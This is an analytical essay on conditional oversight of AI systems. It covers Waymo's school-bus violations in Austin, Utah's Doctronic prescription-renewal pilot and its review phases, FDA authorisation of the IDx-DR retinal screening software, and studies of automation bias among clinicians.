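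Claims Journal (2025) reported that Waymo did not answer when Reuters asked why it had refused. Waymo said it had quickly updated the software and would keep improving it. Pickford recalled that company officials at a November meeting had initially rejected the district's view that the cars threatened students. In its recall report, Waymo pointed out that no collisions had occurred and that the systems for detecting people kept working while a car passed a bus. It also defended its overall record, claiming "twelve times fewer injury crashes" in a statement quoted in TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe*.

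A better argument for Waymo's position is that the proposed limit could have caused more injuries than it prevented, if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in most situations not involving school buses. The limit would have taken the cars off the road across the whole city for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, and many passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. Human drivers also often pass school buses illegally, and the district counts a little over 7,000 such passes, according to School Transportation News.

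That is a good argument against this limit, but not against all limits. Waymo could have kept its cars off bus routes at pick-up and drop-off times, or required two remote assistants to agree before a car passed a stopped bus. Either would have been a reasonable condition while the fix was unproven. The district should also have changed its terms for ending the restriction, since no driver can guarantee to obey the law. It would have been fairer to require a set number of encounters with stopped buses without a violation. After 1,000 such encounters, for example, the true violation rate would very probably be below 0.3%.

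Nobody in Austin could impose even a modest condition. Texas has barred cities from regulating self-driving vehicles since 2017. The state's own authorisation scheme, which requires companies to certify in writing that their vehicles can obey traffic law, did not start until the end of May 2026. NHTSA can investigate a defect and make sure the manufacturer repairs it, but it doesn't license taxi services. The district had documented the weakness and proposed a condition, and Waymo was left to decide whether to adopt it.

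### The position in late 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, known as a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not yet reached a finding.

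Waymo responded that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). Both statements can be true if the later incidents were concentrated in the winter. Austin alone had issued 25 tickets in about seven months, so receiving none anywhere from March to November suggests real progress, even with a long summer holiday. But citations are an incomplete measure, because a camera or a police officer has to record the pass and somebody has to pursue it.

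NHTSA is separately investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The collision did not involve the school bus fault.

### Why a good average doesn't settle it

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers quotes. In a study published in 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same cities. They used police records and adjusted for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt.

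Only a serious flaw in the comparison would reverse differences this large. But the human group includes drunk drivers and teenagers, so a sober, experienced driver in a modern car would be a harder standard to beat. The study also left out freeways, so it could not have revealed the trouble with closed freeway lanes.

Raw crash counts are much less informative because they don't account for how far the cars drove. Travis County, which includes most of Austin, had 15,872 crashes in 2024. Austin recorded two that involved a self-driving car, while the Texas Tribune found almost two dozen in federal data.

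Even an accurate average crash rate can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, one of them at a stopped school bus. Over the same distance, a self-driving fleet has five times as many crashes at stopped school buses but 95% fewer everywhere else. That makes five crashes at buses and about five elsewhere. The fleet is about 90% safer than human drivers overall, but five times as dangerous to children getting off a bus.

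Crash figures also leave out near misses. They don't include a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody, so a fleet could break the school bus law every day and keep a perfect crash record until it hit a child. The useful measure is the number of violations per stopped bus, compared with the same rate for human drivers. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, which would provide the denominator for Waymo's rate. The public still cannot calculate that rate. The blog Bot Mutiny reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) that the total number of incidents is hidden.

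Without that information, Austin's figures are not enough to tell whether Waymos illegally pass stopped buses more or less often than human drivers do. Waymo's 25 tickets come to less than 0.4% of the roughly 7,000 illegal passes the district counts. Assuming both counts cover similar periods, Waymos broke the law less often than human drivers if they made up 1% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, but more than three times as often if they made up 0.1%.

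The average is the right figure for deciding whether to allow robotaxis at all, because a ban would give up their whole benefit. A condition aimed at one weakness gives up much less. After Waymo lost access to freeways in November, it was still providing more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

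## Utah's permission for an AI system to renew prescriptions

Utah can negotiate conditions with an AI company before its product goes into use, whereas nobody in Austin had the power to impose a condition on Waymo. In January 2026, the state let software from the company Doctronic start renewing prescriptions, which normally only a licensed professional may do. A contract lists the drugs the software may renew, the checks it must make and how much of its work physicians must review. An obvious weakness is that the software cannot examine patients, so it relies on prescription records and the patients' own answers.

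### The law Utah waived

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it relax state rules for one company at a time. The agency that regulates the field must also sign the agreement, and a first term can last no more than 12 months. The main purpose is to gather evidence on whether a rule needs changing, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, applicants for healthcare waivers now submit a detailed proposal, which outside experts review, and let the office test the product for failures before anyone signs.

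Doctronic's contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Despite the word "Draft" in the title, all the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to take action over these renewals for practising medicine without a licence, as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. The division also relaxes some telehealth rules and promises not to discipline physicians who serve only as the named prescriber on a renewal and have no direct contact with the patient.

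All other state law stays in force, including privacy law and a patient's right to sue. Utah also cannot waive federal law. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether the software in a later Utah pilot is a medical device that needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The same question applies to Doctronic, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

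Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company's protection then ends. The office therefore doesn't have to prove that the software is unsafe before withdrawing permission.

### What the software may renew

The drug list attached to the agreement has 192 entries, including vitamins, heartburn tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and drugs that prevent blood clots. The agreement excludes controlled substances, such as opioids. The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, determined by the accepted standard of care for each drug, patients must see a clinician in person or by video. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore.

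A patient creates an account, proves their identity through an outside verification company, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks that the name in the photo matches the verified identity. It then searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, to see whether a doctor has since changed the dose or schedule. If so, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise, the software asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests that were due.

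If the software approves the renewal, it sends the prescription to the patient's pharmacy. It must pass the case to a physician if the patient's answers conflict, the case is too complex or there are signs of a complication from the drug. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that an AI system issued the renewal. These handovers are a compensating aid, but the automatic ones work only if the software detects that a case is beyond its abilities. If a patient forgets to mention a new diagnosis, the software may not refer the case.

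Doctronic must report to the office every month on how many requests the software accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with it, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient hospitalized because of a renewal may never tell Doctronic, so the company could miss cases even if it reports honestly. The office says it verifies the key figures, and Utah law requires it to audit companies while their agreements are in force.

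### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in stages. For the first 250 patients (Phase One), a physician reviews every decision before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients (Phase Two), a physician reviews every decision afterwards. In Phase Three, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. They also analyse the escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall performance every year.

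Press accounts describe these phases differently. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Phase Two as already a 10% sample. According to Dinsmore, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a sample of about 10%. The difference matters because a 10% sample of 1,000 patients would mean 100 reviews instead of 1,000.

Part of Dinsmore's version matches a later amendment. According to the office's FAQ, Doctronic could originally move to Phase Two after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines must reach 250 separately. The office must still approve the move. If the groups are the nine classes in the drug list, Doctronic needs 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can leave Phase One.

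The agreement sets benchmarks for each phase but no passing scores. In Phase One, for example, Doctronic must measure how many eligible requests the software approves, how often physicians agree with it and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. According to the FAQ, advancing to the next phase usually requires a numerical agreement rate, but the signed Doctronic agreement doesn't contain one. Phase Three adds benchmarks for patient satisfaction and speed, but software could do well on both by immediately approving every request.

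### What a clean record would prove

Suppose physicians find no serious errors in Phase One. If the software makes serious errors at a true rate *p*, and cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the 95% upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate were higher, *n* cases with no serious errors would occur less than 5% of the time.

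| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 94% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 61% |
| 250 | 1.19% | 29% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.7% |

Even if Phase One found no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate could still be about one in 84 renewals. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include about 1,190 serious errors. Software with a true rate of one in 200 would have a 29% chance of completing 250 cases without one. Phase Two is much more informative, but its reviews take place after the pharmacy has the prescription, so patients are exposed to any errors while the state collects evidence.

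The overall bound is a poor guide to the error rate for any one drug. If one patient in 20 takes a drug to prevent clots, the first 250 patients would include about 12 of them, and 12 cases without an error can't rule out an error rate of 22%. The amendment fixes this serious flaw in the original plan by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group.

The amendment counts prescriptions, while the original agreement counted patients. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third renewal. Several renewals for one person provide less evidence than the same number for different people, because anything the software misses about that person could affect every renewal.

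The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the bound after 250 clean cases doubles to about 2.4%. The calculation assumes that the software stays the same as well, but regular updates are expected under the agreement, and its phase rules don't restart the case count after an update.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months, when physicians were still reviewing every request. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9%, which a second physician then reviewed. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate. Physicians judged the software overly cautious in 31% of the cases it escalated.

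At these rates, the software would recommend about 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and in about 22 neither physician would accept the renewal on the information available. The software would also escalate about 87 cases unnecessarily.

Doctronic's own physicians did the review. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size, which is needed to calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious errors. If there were 250 requests, for example, the software would have recommended 180 renewals, and the 91% agreement rate would be uncertain by about four or five percentage points either way. Even if none of the 180 was a serious error, the upper bound would be 1.65%. This calculation excludes the escalated cases because they can't show whether the software approves renewals safely.

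The 97% figure is biased in the software's favour because the second physician saw only renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also send a random sample of the accepted renewals to a second physician. The office now expects companies in the programme to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other. Officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the Medical Licensing Board, that clinicians agreed with the software as often as with each other. This is encouraging, but agreement does not rule out error, since two physicians can overlook the same drug interaction.

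The high rate of unnecessary escalation is less worrying because it delays the patient but sends the case to a physician. The office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, as quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's other co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would reduce delays, but the earlier agreement rate would not apply to the newly approved requests, which the software would previously have escalated as doubtful.

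About three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, adds that Doctronic had analysed the disagreements between its software and its physicians and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". The absence of incidents is weak evidence about the software, because a physician had authorised every prescription. The disagreements are more informative because they show what the software would have done alone, but Doctronic rated their risk itself.

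An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office believes that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops prevent the software from dispensing controlled substances. Someone trying to deceive the software is not a typical user, but the drug list limits what that person could obtain.

### The Medical Licensing Board asks for a suspension

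On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Board, which advises the state on licensing physicians, had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Its members argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because the dose may need changing, side effects may have appeared, or the drug may have stopped working. Without this reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

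The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that physicians were still approving every renewal, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if the software missed its safety benchmarks. They invited the Board to examine the data and help assess future proposals, but reminded it that its role was advisory.

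A suspension in April would have protected few patients, because a physician was still making the final decision on each prescription. It would also have stopped the collection of evidence that both sides needed. But that argument applies only to Phase One. The officials' promise to cancel if the software missed its benchmarks is also hard to rely on, because the agreement doesn't define what counts as missing them.

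In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, accepted that AI could help with routine work but urged the Board to oppose renewals without prior review. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence first. The College argued that agreement with physicians does not by itself establish safety, and that researchers should also measure whether the software misses important clinical problems or serves some groups of patients worse than others. It also worried that physicians might come to trust the software too readily, which would weaken review in every phase.

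Doctronic's case rests on the harm people suffer when they stop taking their medicine. Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to this, and about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. That difficulty includes being unable to afford the drug, which a quicker renewal doesn't solve. The pilot could still help a rural patient whose prescription has run out and who can't see a doctor for weeks. About three months into the pilot, the office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

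### Health records and riskier drugs

Critics also objected that the software could renew a drug without seeing the patient's medical record. Surescripts shows what pharmacies dispensed, but not a blood test that revealed failing kidneys or a specialist's note advising the patient to stop taking the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considered three responses. The state could require Doctronic to obtain the record or give the patient a free video appointment before renewing. It could require the company to recommend both and document the reason if the patient declined, or it could change nothing. The office chose the second option.

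One of the office's reasons was that other ways of getting a refill also rely on little information. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve refills after a brief look, and a Utah pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. This weakens the Board's claim that every refill involves a reassessment. But the office conceded that a pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine them, and a patient's history matters most for the long-term illnesses in Doctronic's pilot.

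The office's other arguments are weaker. It worried that a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. Yet those people could have taken the free video appointment, so only patients who refused it would have lost access. The office also argued that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the memorandum itself lists kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes laboratory checks for several others.

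Those proposals are much closer to the conditions on a driving licence, since each addresses a particular danger. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding, the software would have to ask about bruising, blood in the urine, planned surgery and similar warning signs. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90 and have current laboratory results on file. The office proposed banning automatic renewal of short courses of prednisone and similar drugs. It also recommended removing flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat, from Doctronic's list. The list no longer includes flecainide or butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills.

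The memorandum also addressed who pays if a renewal injures someone. Doctronic's terms of service had stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and had capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. According to its current FAQ, companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must insure themselves or buy malpractice cover. However, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind such software has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs the prescription.

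The FAQ also describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched". This seems to conflict with the agreement, in which the division gives up its power to discipline a physician who only provides a name for the software's renewals. An injured patient can still sue, but that physician no longer has one of the usual incentives to check carefully.

### The pilot and its successors in late 2026

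Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in Phase One seven months into its partnership with the state. The office's FAQ, which covers pilots approved as late as October 2026, explains how a group of medicines can advance but doesn't report that any has. On that evidence, physicians have continued to check every renewal, although Utah has in principle permitted renewals without prior physician review.

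The agreement's 12 months ended on 24 October 2026. The contract allows one extension of up to a year, while the FAQ mentions up to two. The FAQ also says that renewal is not automatic and that the office decides whether to continue. The state has commissioned an independent evaluation to validate Doctronic's data. The evaluators could settle much of the dispute by having physicians independent of the company review a random sample of cases without seeing the software's decision.

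Utah has meanwhile approved more companies. Legion Health's software renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs for stable patients, again excluding controlled substances, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*. In October 2026, the state announced pilots with August AI for routine refills and with Expect Fitness for pelvic floor therapy, but neither had begun by 8 October. Outside evaluators will also conduct technical and clinical reviews of new applicants.

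Nolla Health's pilot goes further because its software can issue a first prescription. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the software treats adults with non-severe acne and can choose only among approved topical treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

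Nolla's software has a harder task than renewing a drug that a doctor has already chosen, because it must assess the condition and choose the treatment. Yet 100 cases without an error would leave an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate, more than twice the bound for Doctronic's first 250. The lower stakes help justify the smaller number of cases, since the wrong acne cream will rarely do as much harm as the wrong decision about a blood thinner.

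## Medical AI cleared for a stated use

Utah waived state law to let Doctronic operate. Companies with medical AI more often apply to the FDA, which authorises a device for a stated use. The device's label sets the scope of the permission by stating which patients it suits, what equipment it needs and what the clinic should do with the result. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. It detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that is a leading cause of blindness in working-age Americans. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has renamed it LumineticsCore.

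Staff at a primary care clinic take two photographs of each retina and upload them. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO, 2018), the software then returns one of two results: more than mild retinopathy detected, with advice to see an eye specialist, or negative, with advice to be screened again in 12 months.

### The trial behind the permission

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial on which the FDA mainly relied. The company paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from the results until the end. In 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. A professional photographer then took wider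 images of the same eyes, along with scans of retinal thickness. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without knowing what the software had found.

Both the software and the experts produced usable results for 819 people. The experts found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them, and the software detected 173 of those cases. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it detects, was 87.2% after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%). Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears, was 90.7%.

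The software's estimated sensitivity exceeded its 85% target, as Abràmoff and colleagues write, but the confidence interval extends well below 85%, and the formal statistical analysis only tested whether the true figure was above 75%. An almost identical version had achieved 97% on a laboratory set of images. The trial's figure was lower partly because beginners took the photographs and the experts examined more of the retina than the software did. If the FDA had relied on the laboratory result, it would have expected the software to miss 3% of cases, when it missed about 13% in the trial.

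The FDA accepted the risk of missed cases because retinopathy usually progresses slowly and the patient should return within a year. Most of the missed cases were also less serious. The software detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening retinopathy. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes detected between 33% and 73% of cases against the same grading standard, although those studies involved different patients.

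If the software misses a patient's disease, testing the patient again the same week will probably give the same result. In a smaller study, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and for 23 of them the software gave an identical result every time it had usable images. Screening a year later helps mainly because the disease may have become easier to see. But Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. Repeat screening is therefore least likely to catch missed cases among people who skip examinations, the group that screening in primary care is meant to reach.

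### A reason for each limit

Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* gives the current label. Most of the label's limits correspond to something the trial left out or did badly. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives further reasons for these limits.

| Limit on the label | Weakness or missing evidence |
|---|---|
| Adults aged 22 or over | The trial enrolled nobody younger |
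| No earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | The trial excluded people who already had the diagnosis |
| No blurred vision, floaters or uncorrectable loss of sight | The trial excluded people with these symptoms, who need an eye specialist whatever the software finds |
| Not pregnant | Retinopathy can worsen quickly in pregnancy, so 12 months may be too long to wait |
| No earlier laser treatment, injections or retinal surgery | The trial excluded people with treated eyes |
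| Topcon NW400 camera only | The software analysed images from no other camera in the trial |
| No use for other eye diseases | The software did not flag 6 of 11 people with a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of 26 with possible signs of macular degeneration |

The FDA also requires the company to provide a training programme, because a poor photograph can hide disease.

Some of these limits address a measured weakness, while others only mark where testing stopped. The software might work well on a 19-year-old or with another camera. Removing a limit of the second kind takes new evidence, but not necessarily better software. For example, Digital Diagnostics wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes how the company adapted its system and ran a new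 trial at eight practices in 2023. The AAO reported that a competing product, EyeArt, is cleared for use with two Canon cameras.

### When the software can't read the photographs

IDx-DR first checks whether the photographs are in focus, well exposed and centred on the right part of the eye. In the trial, an operator whose pictures failed this check could try three times, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and try three more times. About a quarter of patients needed the drops.

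The software gave no result for 33 of the 852 people whom the experts could grade. Ten of the 33 had more than mild retinopathy, a slightly higher proportion than among the rest. If clinics had treated "no result" as a negative result, the software would have caught 83% of cases (173 of 208) instead of 87%. Under the label, clinics must therefore retest these patients immediately or refer them to a specialist. This handover is more dependable than the one in Doctronic's system, because software can detect a blurred photograph but not a diagnosis that the patient forgot to mention.

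Among people who completed the trial's procedures, 13% of Black participants (34 of 265) lacked a usable result from the software or the experts, compared with 6% of white participants (34 of 557). Abràmoff and colleagues reported no significant difference by race, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance in groups of this size. Cataracts and other clouding of the lens were also much more common among people without a usable result. The headline sensitivity excludes everyone in this group.

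### Approving updates in advance

The 2017 trial tested one locked version of IDx-DR, and the company has changed the product since. According to Innolitics, when the company updated the user interface in 2021, it ran a new usability study but relied on the original trial for evidence of clinical accuracy. That is reasonable if only the interface changes. Retraining the model is riskier, because a new version can have the same average accuracy as the old one and still be worse for some patients.

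IDx's original application included a protocol that defined how large a change would require a new application to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan goes further, because the FDA approves a list of specific future changes that the company can then make without applying again. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the provision covers all medical devices.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains that a plan for changing an AI device should have three parts. The company first describes each change it intends to make. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and release it, and what score the new version must reach. Finally, it assesses the risks of each change and of all the changes together. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. For instance, a company could retrain its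 model on more data from the same kind of patient, but would generally need a new application for the device to treat a different disease.

The FDA's example is a system that highlights possible cancers during imaging. Its plan lets the company speed up detection as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. The company retrains the model, finds that it processes images 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, records the result and releases the update. To change the dose of the imaging drug that comes with the system, the company would have to apply to the FDA, because the plan does not cover that change.

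The company runs these tests itself, so the pass mark and the number of attempts matter. Suppose a plan requires a sensitivity of at least 85% in a test on 198 people with the disease, the number in the IDx-DR trial. A retrained version with a true sensitivity of 82% has about a 13% chance of passing. If the company tries five such versions, each on a new group of patients, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. A good plan would therefore limit attempts or make the company report its failures.

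Many companies get a device authorised by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The law lets them compare the new device only with the version of the existing one that the FDA reviewed, not with a version later changed under a plan. Otherwise, accuracy could decline gradually, with each small loss becoming the starting point for the next. The FDA can also require a company to notify it if a device stops working as intended under its plan.

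Few devices have such plans so far. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026. Twelve of them referred to a plan. Companies can also use a shorter application for some changes to their own devices. The FDA took a median of 29 days to decide on these shorter applications, compared with about 170 days for an ordinary application of the same type.

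### The rules in late 2026

The FDA's current advice on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The agency has also drafted wider guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives and intends to finalise it by autumn 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

Generative AI is harder to fit into a system of stated uses because the same model can answer almost any question. The FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026 and plans to draft guidance. Its proposal would assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business group, supports that approach but wants the FDA to refine it. Under the FDA's proposal,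 IDx-DR would count as highly independent, though a wrong result is usually recoverable.

Britain may monitor devices more closely after release. A national commission has recommended introducing some AI products in stages, at healthcare providers that can show they are ready, while their manufacturers collect the evidence for full authorisation. It also wants more regular performance reports and fines for manufacturers that break the rules, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The government has not yet decided how much of this to adopt.

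### Who checks that clinics follow the label?

A retinal photograph doesn't show whether the patient is pregnant or has been seeing floaters, so clinic staff have to ask. Nobody routinely checks that they do. The FDA controls what a company may sell and claim, but federal law generally lets clinicians use a legally marketed device on their own patients as they judge best, even outside its label. A doctor who uses IDx-DR to screen a 19-year-old, who is below the labeled age, is therefore generally not breaking federal law, unlike a driver who violates a daylight-only restriction.

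That freedom is limited, because since 2022 the FDA has been able to ban a particular use of a device while leaving its other uses legal. It must first find that the use involves substantial deception or an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury. If a change to the label could solve the problem, the company gets a chance to make it. This power suits clearly dangerous uses, but it would do little about occasional lapses across many clinics.

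Liability gives clinics another reason to follow the label. Digital Diagnostics accepts contractual liability for its software's results, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. A company is unlikely to accept liability for results in patients its label excludes.

Reports of harm are a weak check on software like this. Manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and hospitals have reporting duties too. But the federal reporting rules exempt doctors' offices, where IDx-DR is meant to be used. A missed case may also be discovered only years later, when the patient has lost some sight and no longer connects the loss with a screening test.

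*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's adverse event database for 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, nearly all about a few products. The low numbers for the other devices are weak evidence that they are safe, because the database is designed to record individual malfunctions. A model that has become slightly less accurate for one group of patients produces no obvious malfunction to report.

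Recalls show that many problems appear early. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation. A recall does not necessarily mean that a patient was harmed, and companies can often correct software without withdrawing it. A device may also avoid a recall only because nobody monitors it.

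IDx-DR's trial was unusually demanding. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the public summaries of 903 AI devices. Only 505 of the summaries reported a clinical performance study, and 218 stated that none had been done. Some low-risk software may not need a trial, but without one a company has much less evidence for setting limits like those on IDx-DR's label.

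### Do clinicians catch AI errors?

IDx-DR works without a reviewer, but most medical AI gives its output to a clinician, who makes the final decision. Human review is also the most common way that regulators and companies propose to compensate for weaknesses in AI systems generally. It can only do so if the reviewer notices the system's errors.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

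| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study included only five such radiologists, so their figure is imprecise. Some of the mammograms may also have been difficult, and the study did not measure how the same radiologists would have rated them without a suggestion. But difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 60 points among the inexperienced group.

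Training doctors to use AI critically does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. One group's recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases, and the other group's contained none.

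The doctors given flawed recommendations scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (interval 7 to 21). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. Both groups had AI help, so the trial shows how much the errors affected the doctors' reasoning, but it can't show whether they would have done better without AI. The doctors worked from written cases and had no patient to examine.

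Doctronic's physician reviewers may be prone to the same mistakes. A reviewer who misses 80% of the errors still gives some protection, but much less than "a physician checks every decision" suggests. Human review, like telescopic glasses, can satisfy a rule even if no one has shown that it reduces harm.

### Losing the skill to review

A reviewer who relies on AI every day may also become worse at the task. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) investigates whether this happened at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but still did some examinations without it, depending on the date.

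The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced the system, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5) is large enough to matter because undetected adenomas can turn into cancer.

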